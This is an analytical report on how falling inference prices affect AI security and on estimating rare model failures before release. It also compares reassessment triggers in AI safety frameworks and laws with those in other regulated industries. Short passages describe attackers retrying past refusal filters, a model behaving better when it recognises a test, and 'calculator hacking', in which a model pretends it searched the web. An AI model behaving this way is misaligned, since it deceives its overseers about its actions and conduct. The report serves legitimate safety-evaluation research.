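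Too few people can check reports and write fixes. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, wrote that unpaid volunteers do most of this work for JavaScript software. The security team of the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many such projects, stopped work for almost three weeks in the autumn so its members could rest. Cheaper tokens would let Anthropic add findings faster but would not give the volunteers more time, unless models also took over much of the checking and fixing.

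Companies that repair their own code can move faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic said they were this fast largely because they did not have to go through volunteers. Opus 4.7 was publicly available, so the work did not depend on special access.

Providers can also use inference to filter requests and monitor their customers. OpenAI reported that, in a test of attempts to trick its models into helping with forbidden hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent, so attackers would have to send nearly five times as many requests to get the same number through. But an attacker can keep trying, and if ten attempts each had an independent 8.5 per cent chance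 of getting through, the chance that at least one did would be 59 per cent.

A provider has to notice people who repeatedly try to get around its safeguards, so it must check whole accounts as well as single requests. OpenAI made its safeguards better at following a request across several conversations, and it refuses more kinds of requests from accounts it considers risky. Cheaper inference makes it affordable to check more conversations this way.

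### Which side gains more

Attackers can often automate more of their work than defenders can, because they can easily tell whether it succeeded. Martin reported that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, made this argument in September. An attacker's program either gets in or it doesn't, and a failed attempt may do him little harm. A defender who makes a mistake can shut down the system he is protecting, so a person has to approve each step. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) similarly expected AI to strengthen defences eventually, but more slowly than it helped attackers.

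In the smart-contract benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro's fixes blocked 98.9 per cent of attacks, but only 1.1 per cent of the fixes passed the full test, because most also stopped legitimate users from using the contract. The best model at fixing flaws, Claude Opus 4.7, passed in 21.3 per cent of all cases and 11.1 per cent of hard ones. The top models' scores for exploiting flaws stayed above 25 per cent even on hard cases.

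Anthropic had a similar experience with cryptography. Its researchers could test the attack on HAWK by running it, but an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method, would have needed an impossible amount of data to run. Mythos Preview found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Criminals rarely face this kind of checking, because they have little use for an attack they cannot run.

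Defenders have an advantage when one fix protects many people, because an attacker usually has to pay again for each victim. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker imitate a bank's website. If finding and fixing such a flaw cost $100,000 and the fix reached a billion devices, that would be a hundredth of a cent per device.

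This advantage is largest for software that updates itself, because its users don't have to do anything. If thousands of companies each have to install a fix, many will do so late, and publishing the fix can put them in more danger. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, leaving less time to install the fix. Cheaper inference means attackers can afford to do this for flaws they would once have ignored. Some defences don't require finding new flaws. The NCSC said that established good practice could have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen.

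The balance also depends on how long defenders have a capability to themselves. If open-weight models reached Mythos Preview's level after the 4 to 7 months that the AI Security Institute measured for earlier models, attackers would have gained an equivalent without safeguards sometime between August and November 2026. That delay was probably long enough for Mozilla, which had fixed its 271 flaws by May, but too short for most of the open-source projects, whose maintainers had not received most of the findings by September.

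## What tests before release can show about rare failures

Before a model is released, its developer has to estimate, mostly from tests, how often it will fail. Even a model that passes thousands of tests may fail many times a day once it is widely used.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time, independently. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high failure rate would make a clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against a high rate. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set the chance of a clean run at 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

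(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* independent tests without a failure, a developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded up.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
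| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

A model that passes 10,000 tests may fail less often than the upper limit, or never, but the tests alone cannot rule out 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The tests also have to be independent, so 10,000 rewordings of the same hundred questions don't count as 10,000 tests.

Under the rule, testing would have to grow in proportion to use to keep total failures below a fixed number. To be 95 per cent confident of fewer than 100 failures in a billion uses, a developer needs 30 million tests without a failure. If a price cut raises expected use to five billion, the same limit requires 150 million.

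### Lessons from aircraft and cars

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, uses the example of a flight-control system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Running one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

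Passenger aircraft need very low failure rates because airlines fly so much. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a common requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far these cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take about 12.5 years to do this. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take the same fleet about 400 years, or 8.8 billion miles.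 Injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to test whether the cars matched human drivers on injuries.

AI developers can test much faster, because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once and a short request takes seconds. At Luna's reduced price, 275 million requests like the email sorter's would cost about $143,000. So for simple tasks, neither time nor the cost of computing is the main obstacle to testing.

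Littlewood and Strigini asked how much confidence a clean run should give someone who starts with no opinion about a system. If it has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it lasts a further time *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run without a failure therefore has a 50 per cent chance of running for as long again. If we count uses instead of hours, a model that has had 10,000 uses without a failure has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting through the next billion without one.

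People usually have reasons besides testing to trust a system. In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who had revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem pointed out that nobody would build a self-driving car without many precautions. He added that how confident people can be after a period of safe driving still depends heavily on how much confidence those precautions justified beforehand. In other fields, engineers gain that confidence from simple designs and small changes to proven products. These are weaker reasons to trust a language model, because engineers cannot work out its behaviour from its design.

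Finding and fixing failures improves reliability less and less as testing continues, because the most common failures tend to appear first. As testers fixed bugs in one military-style command system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew nearly twelve times, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, but the average time between failures grew less than four times, from 289 to 1,054 units.

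### Forecasting from near misses

A test that records only whether a model passed discards useful information, because some passes are closer to failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this information to forecast failures that had not yet occurred in testing. For each test question, they measured the "elicitation probability", the chance that the model gives a certain kind of bad answer to that question. For example, a model might give a dangerous answer to a question once in 10,000 tries.

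They converted each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which spreads out very small probabilities. They took the ten highest scores in the test set and, for each, estimated *S*, the fraction of all questions that would score higher. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records and rare extremes, log *S* often falls in a straight line as the score rises:

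log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*

They fitted *a* and *b* to the ten scores and extended the line. In a deployment with *n* questions, the riskiest one should score near −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, the point where *S* is 1/*n*.

A hypothetical test with 1,000 questions shows how quickly the risk can rise. The method gives the last three rows of this table if the line passes through the first two.

| Question | Chance of a dangerous answer | Basis |
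|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| Riskiest 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| Riskiest 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| Riskiest 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| Riskiest 1 in a million | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of questions halves the number of zeros in the odds that the most effective question draws a dangerous answer, for example from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. A developer that asked each of the 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see no dangerous answer, but by the forecast, a million questions would include one that draws a dangerous answer about a third of the time.

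Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a version of Claude without the usual safety training write as many as 100,000 requests for each substance. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast how risky the riskiest request would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of the tests, they measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's word probabilities without generating answers.

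The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 72 per cent of the time. With 900 test requests and a deployment of 90,000, the figure was 86 per cent. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the 28 per cent of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method.

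In a smaller trial, researchers generated real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of information. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts were right about whether any request would succeed more than half the time. Such forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer of a problem, but too imprecise to show that a model is safe.

The largest deployments in these experiments were about a thousand times the size of the test set. Predicting from 1,000 tests to a billion uses requires extending the line a million-fold, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far. The test and deployment requests also came from the same source, which would rarely be true in practice.

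Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, studied what happens when the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt. In one experiment, models had to keep a password secret. Unusually effective attacks made up 0.32 per cent of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts cannot predict the result of an attack unlike any of them. The problem also arose with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested.

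To address this, they trained the model to make its worst failures easier to predict. This reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold in the password game. But in an early attempt, the forecast improved while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11 per cent to over 50 per cent. They prevented this by blocking changes that would improve the forecast by making the model riskier. The method has worked only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and a model trained to get low risk scores may learn to fail in ways that the scores don't measure.

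### Asking the same question thousands of times

Most safety tests use each question once or a few times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five open-weight models 313 harmful questions, without tricks to get around their safeguards. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6 per cent of the questions harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent when it answered each question 10,000 times with some randomness. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

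An AI judge decided which answers were harmful, and with this many answers even a very accurate judge can give misleading results. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would report at least one harmful answer for 63 per cent of the questions, even if the model were perfectly safe. But the same judge flagged far fewer questions for Olmo than for Llama, so false alarms probably cannot explain most of Llama's result.

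Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to avoid generating so many answers. They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times less likely under the original. The original model's failure rate is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000.

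Other researchers have since tried to measure even rarer failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion by dividing a rare event into more common stages. If a model has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching each of three stages from the one before, its chance of reaching the last is 1 in a million, and testers can measure each stage separately. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that devotes more of the testing budget to half-finished answers that seem likely to turn harmful.

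These methods make the rule of three less restrictive because testers don't have to wait for failures to happen by chance. But a precise estimate of the failure rate for one question may not apply to a similar one. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### When people use the model for something else

A larger sample reduces uncertainty about the kind of use the developer sampled but reveals little about other kinds. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability depends on where people use it, and that engineers could not use tests in one environment to predict its reliability in another.

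Suppose a developer tests a model on a million past requests, 100 of which ask it to approve a refund, and it makes no mistakes. By the rule of three, the overall failure rate is below 3 in a million, so a billion uses with the same mix of requests should include fewer than 3,000 failures. But only 100 of the tests involved refunds, so the limit for refund requests is 3 in 100. If a price cut makes refund requests a tenth of the next billion uses, the tests cannot rule out 3 million refund failures.

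A bigger random sample is a poor solution, because the developer would need 10 billion past requests to find a million about refunds. It could write a million refund tests instead, but only if it expected customers to use the model for refunds. Misuse is even harder to sample, because attackers change their requests to suit the model.

Test results can depend heavily on the mix of requests the tester assumes users will send. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computation on a request. The estimates varied substantially with the model and the assumed mix.

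### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests more realistic by using what customers have already asked. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes a method that OpenAI later used for GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model rewrites replies in a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, and other models then look for new kinds of misbehaviour and count instances of known kinds. These counts serve as forecasts, which OpenAI checks after release by repeating the counts on real conversations.

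Williams and colleagues checked the replay method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. Across several releases, they compared replay with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed at least 1.5-fold, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, and the usual tests in 7.

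For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no more accurate on average than simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It also did better in 8 of the 11 cases with larger changes, which developers most need to know about.

The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of that error came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Without such differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

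That is some evidence that changes in what people ask matter less than one might fear. Forecasts based on WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 also support this. They were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. But both sets contain ordinary chat. Williams and colleagues left out API and business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so their results don't cover the high-volume work that a cheap model like Luna does. They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while one model was on sale than between that model and the next, although some of this variation came from changes OpenAI made to the product.

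Another advantage of replay is that a model is less likely to recognise it as a test than it is with traditional tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests, it labelled 99 to 100 per cent of the traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.1 per cent of the replayed conversations and 5.4 per cent of the real ones. Running more of the traditional tests would not have made them harder to recognise.

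The rule of three still limits what replay can find. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Outside researchers are limited further because, according to OpenAI, AI companies usually cannot share private conversations with them.

Agents are harder to replay, because their actions change files and databases, and an untested model should not have access to a company's live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses, using the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, records of past tool use and read-only access to some network services. When a model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, almost the same as guessing. When the simulating model did not have this extra information, the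 figure was only 11.6 per cent.

### Which parts of testing get cheaper

Falling inference prices also make tests cheaper to run. Suppose a developer wants to be 95 per cent confident that an email sorter like the one built on Luna will make fewer than 100 serious mistakes. The developer expects a billion uses at Luna's launch price, or five billion after the 80 per cent cut. People who earn $30 an hour spend one minute checking each test result.

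| | Before the price cut | After the price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Expected uses | 1 billion | 5 billion |
| Clean tests needed | 30 million | 150 million |
| Cost of tokens | $78,000 | $78,000 |
| Cost of human checking | $15 million | $75 million |

The token bill stays the same because the example assumes an elasticity of one. At a lower elasticity, it would fall. Developers can therefore afford to run more tests as use grows, but they cannot afford to have people check all the results. Butler and Finelli noted in 1993 that, for software too, deciding whether an answer is correct often takes longer than running the program.

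An AI grader can do much of the checking. If it wrongly flags one result in 1,000, people have to check only 150,000 of the 150 million, which costs $75,000. But the grader may also miss real failures. If it catches a share *c* of them, the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean run rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*c* × *n*), so a grader that misses half the failures doubles the limit. To measure *c*, the developer needs people to find and label real failures, including some that the grader missed.

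Adding more graders helps less than their number suggests, because they make many of the same mistakes. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) cites a study in which nine leading models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. Hill argues that cheap machine evaluation could lead a company to check all its transactions instead of a tenth of them. But he separates the price of running a model from the costs of deciding what counts as a failure, gathering evidence, validating the grader and handling exceptions, which don't fall in proportion to token prices.

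Expert knowledge also remains expensive when inference prices fall. Clinicians helped OpenAI improve ChatGPT's replies, for example, and their time costs the same whatever the price of a token. Models may take over some of this work as they improve, but a developer would first have to compare the models' judgements with those of experts.

Realistic test settings may also stay expensive. A model can imitate a company's tools cheaply, but OpenAI's simulation was convincing only because OpenAI had saved the original conversations, code and tool records. If customers start giving a model a job only after its price falls, no such records exist for that job before the price cut.

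## What triggers a safety assessment, in AI and in other industries

Tests before release reveal little about jobs that customers only think of later, so it matters what prompts a developer to reassess a model. Under their published rules, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do so mainly when a model gains abilities, when a set time has passed or when something goes wrong. Neither these rules nor American state laws name a price cut or a rise in the volume of use as a trigger. European law comes closer, because a change in how people use a model can require a new assessment, but it sets no level of use that makes one mandatory. Regulators of chemicals, online platforms, aircraft and medicines have each decided differently how scrutiny should depend on scale.

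### Company frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers that have published a safety framework. These frameworks deal with catastrophes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Even millions of misfiled emails and mistaken refunds would fall far short of this definition.

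Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, in effect since July), the company publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly available models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks. If Anthropic cut the price of an existing model by 80 per cent, the next Risk Report would cover that model anyway, but the cut would not bring the report forward. Use can change a lot between reports. For example, use of GPT-5.6 Luna on OpenRouter grew 14-fold within three weeks of a discount. In 2024, Anthropic doubled the interval between tests of its models from three months to six to avoid rushed and lower-quality tests (Anthropic, 2026).

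Anthropic takes some account of how models are used. Its table of dangers has a column headed "Capability or usage threshold", and one entry concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Risk Reports must also cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. These conditions depend on what people trust a model to do, so the number of requests it handles does not determine whether it meets them.

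OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies to every new frontier model that the company plans to release. It also applies to an existing model if its deployment conditions change so much that the old assessment no longer reasonably applies. OpenAI's examples are letting customers train the model further, releasing its weights and adding significant features. The list is open-ended, and an internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, so OpenAI could treat a large price cut as such a change. It announced no new assessment when it cut Luna's price in July.

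A gain in capability gets much more attention than a fall in price. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its safety framework after its Astra model came close to the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. By 1 September, after gathering more evidence and running more tests, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet that threshold. Astra therefore needed stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

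OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties. It says that OpenAI will update its risk report for a model covered by the EU's AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. One example it gives is a change in the model's use that materially increases risk. This is the closest that any of the three companies' rules come to a trigger based on usage. A tenfold rise in volume might qualify, but only if OpenAI judged that it made a catastrophe more likely.

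Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. A model that had only become cheaper would not need an update under this rule, even if its use had grown greatly. The cheapest models may not be covered at all, because the review applies to the most capable ones.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the improvement could undermine the case for accepting the risks. The company considers the scale of use when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, noting that small, private releases may be much less dangerous than large or public ones. A release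 to a few trusted testers may not need the full assessment. Monitoring after release may lead the company to revise its conclusions, but it has not set an amount of growth in use that would require this.

| Possible trigger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Extra analysis if significantly more capable | Yes, for frontier models | Yes, for frontier models |
| Existing model improves | Extra analysis if significantly more capable | Yes, if the gain is unexpectedly large | Yes, if it could undermine the safety case |
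| Time | Report every 3 to 6 months | Decision every 6 months on the most capable models, under EU rules | Periodic review of models with certain abilities |
| Incident | No separate trigger | Yes, under EU rules | May lead to an update |
| Change in use | Large-scale autonomous research inside the company | Yes, if it materially increases risk, under EU rules | May lead to an update |
| Price cut or higher volume | Not named | Not named | Not named |

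Falling costs could still push a model over one of the thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Suppose a model could do the work at 20 times the cost of the staff. If the cost of running it fell by 80 per cent, it would cost four times as much as the staff and meet the threshold without any change in its abilities. Google DeepMind's threshold for replacing a research team similarly requires "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". In both cases the relevant cost is what the company spends to run the model, so a price cut that only reduced its profit margin would make no difference.

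### European law

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties. They must evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also add a model based on the criteria in Annex XIII, which include its size, training data, capabilities, reach and number of registered end users. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

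The threshold of 10,000 business users helps determine which models the rules cover. Reaching it does not by itself require an assessment, and it changes nothing for a model already covered because of its training. The threshold also counts customers rather than use, so a company that sends a million requests a day counts the same as one that sends ten. A price cut could multiply requests fivefold without adding any business users. But the criterion does allow the Commission to act on a cheap, popular model that took relatively little computing to train, which a rule based only on training would not cover.

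Most large developers follow the Act through a voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. The code, from which OpenAI took its rules on updating reports, requires a developer to update its report when something materially undermines the case for accepting a model's risks. Examples include new capabilities, a material change in the model's use, a serious incident or near miss, and evidence that the original tests were not valid. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market.

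The code also requires an update every six months for a developer's most capable models. One exception lets the developer skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies, tools and access are all unchanged. OpenAI's version of this exception mentions only capabilities.

The code also lists the numbers of business and end users among the factors that can increase a model's risk, and gives user access as one possible basis for timing lighter tests. Developers must write down the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting the risks would fail. A developer could name a level of use, such as a billion requests a day, as one of these conditions, but the code doesn't require it.

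### American state laws and the $500 million line

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, as the National Law Review explains. A price cut doesn't modify a model, so it doesn't require a new report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. It must explain how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with the law and kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary framework.

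New York's RAISE Act has the same revenue threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to have a yearly independent audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first such requirement in any state. An auditor might notice that a model's use had grown tenfold, but the growth would not bring the audit forward. The main duties in all three laws depend on releases, incidents and dates, not on a model's price or how much it is used.

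The $500 million threshold measures the size of a company. California's legislators added a revenue threshold to the bill, initially $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller startups, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The final law counts the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates from all sources in the previous calendar year. That includes a search company's advertising income, but people who download a free open-weight model and run it themselves add nothing to its developer's revenue.

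Revenue is a poor guide to use when prices are falling, because at a price elasticity of demand of one it stays the same however much use grows. At that elasticity, a developer that earns $450 million a year, all from selling tokens, and cuts its prices by 80 per cent would sell five times as many tokens and still earn $450 million.

| Elasticity | Use after the cut | Annual revenue after the cut |
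|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | $201 million |
| 1 | 5.0 times | $450 million |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times | $1,006 million |

The developer crosses the revenue threshold only in the last case. At an elasticity of 0.5, a developer that started with revenue of $600 million would fall below the threshold, to $268 million, and would no longer have the duties of a large developer, even as use of its models more than doubled. An elasticity near one is realistic, since Ramp found that American businesses used more tokens in August and September 2026 but spent the same amount.

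As prices fall, a developer can sell more tokens before its annual revenue reaches the $500 million threshold. At $1 per million tokens, it reaches the threshold after selling 500 trillion tokens in a year, compared with 5,000 trillion at 10 cents. A developer with revenue of $50 billion has the same duties as one that has just passed $500 million.

### Chemicals

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, ties testing to volume most directly. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency, and the information it must supply increases with volume in four steps.

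| Tonnes a year, per company | Examples of what each step adds |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | Skin irritation, damage to bacterial genes, short-term harm to water fleas |
| 10 or more | A 28-day toxicity study, short-term harm to fish, a chemical safety assessment |
| 100 or more | A 90-day toxicity study, effects on unborn animals, long-term harm to aquatic life |
| 1,000 or more | Effects on fertility and offspring, sometimes a cancer study |

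The legislators used tonnage because it indicates how much people and the environment might be exposed to a substance. A company that reaches the next tonnage step must immediately tell the agency what further information it needs, even though the substance is the same. Luna was in a similar position in July 2026, when a lower price made much greater use likely although the model had not changed. Under a rule like this one, greater use would have required deeper tests.

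REACH also accounts for cases where volume is a poor guide to risk. A company can leave out some studies if it shows that exposure is negligible, for instance because the substance stays inside sealed equipment. When the EU phased in the law, it gave companies less time to register substances known to cause cancer than other substances sold in the same quantities. A similar rule for AI could require less of a developer whose model only drafts text for people to check, and more of one whose model can delete records.

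The comparison is weaker for testing, because chemical test results carry over better to new uses. A substance that damages the liver at a certain dose will do so in a paint factory and in a kitchen, so further studies of it remain useful wherever it ends up. A language model's failure rate depends on the job, and a thorough test of how well it sorts email is little help in predicting how often it will fail at handling refunds. Chemical companies also usually have time to plan, because they have to build or convert plants before output can grow tenfold. REACH counts tonnes per company, so ten importers that each bring in 90 tonnes all stay below the 100-tonne threshold, although together they bring in 900. The same gap would appear if regulators counted the use of an open-weight model separately for each company that hosts it.

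### Online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act sets a single threshold for safety assessments, an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population. The Commission can designate an online platform or search engine that reaches it as "very large". Services must publish their user numbers every six months. Four months after designation, a service must assess the risks it creates, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and children. It must repeat the assessment every year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It must also pay for an independent audit each year. The legislators reasoned that the biggest services influence public debate, trade and safety in ways that smaller ones cannot, so a design that is a minor problem on a small service can be a problem for society on a very large one.

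The act shows that regulators can base duties on how many people use a service, even when the service produces nothing physical and can grow within months. AI companies can count users too. In 2025, OpenAI reported an average of about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature. The act's rule on new features is also relevant to AI because it requires a new assessment when a service starts doing something different, as a model does when customers first let it issue refunds.

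A count of users misses much of the use of cheap models, as does the AI Act's count of business users. The people whose emails Luna sorts don't have OpenAI accounts, so they would not be counted. The number of users matters even less for misuse, since a single skilled attacker can do great damage. The Digital Services Act also has only one user threshold, so a platform with 400 million users has the same basic duties as one with 46 million.

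### Aircraft

Aviation regulators in Europe and the United States require that any system failure that would destroy an airliner happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The guidance for manufacturers derives this limit from past accidents. Serious accidents used to occur about once in a million flight hours, and about a tenth of them resulted from failures of aircraft systems, which is about one in ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 systems whose failure could be catastrophic, and they divided this rate equally among them.

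The limit doesn't tighten when airlines buy more aircraft. Regulators chose it so that they would not expect any one of these failures to occur during the whole life of all aircraft of a type, but a larger fleet makes that less certain. At the permitted rate, a given failure has a 10 per cent chance of occurring within 30 years in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, and about a 39 per cent chance in a fleet of 5,000.

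Growth has nevertheless led governments to demand lower accident rates. In the 1990s Boeing projected that, if the rate stayed the same, growing traffic would lead to an airliner crash almost every week by 2015. A US presidential commission cited this projection in 1997 and called for an 80 per cent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. An AI developer would need the same cut in its failure rate to offset a fivefold increase in use.

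Regulators also calculate the risk to a whole fleet when they discover a fault in aircraft already in service. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration used the chance of another crash per flight and the amount of flying it expected to estimate that the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected the fault. The regulator still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software, and a second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. An AI developer that found a rare failure could similarly estimate how many times it would occur from the failure rate and the number of requests it expected, but the estimate would reduce the risk only if someone acted on it.

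The once-in-a-billion limit is hard to apply to AI. Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a sensor fails and add a backup that fails independently, but every copy of a model has the same flaws. Even for ordinary software, aviation regulators require stricter development and checking where a failure would be more serious, rather than asking manufacturers to prove such a rate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that safety arguments for AI are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. Airlines also need approval to use an aircraft in certain new ways, such as flying a twin-engine plane on long ocean routes, while customers can usually give a model a new job without approval.

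### Medicines

Medicines regulators accept that trials before approval will miss rare harms. For a drug taken long-term for a condition that isn't life-threatening, international guidelines recommend testing it on about 1,500 people in total, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. Under the rule of three, which the guidelines apply, if none of the 100 people has a particular serious reaction, the true rate over a year is probably no more than 3 per cent. With 1,500 people the limit is 0.2 per cent, which would still allow 2,000 cases among a million patients.

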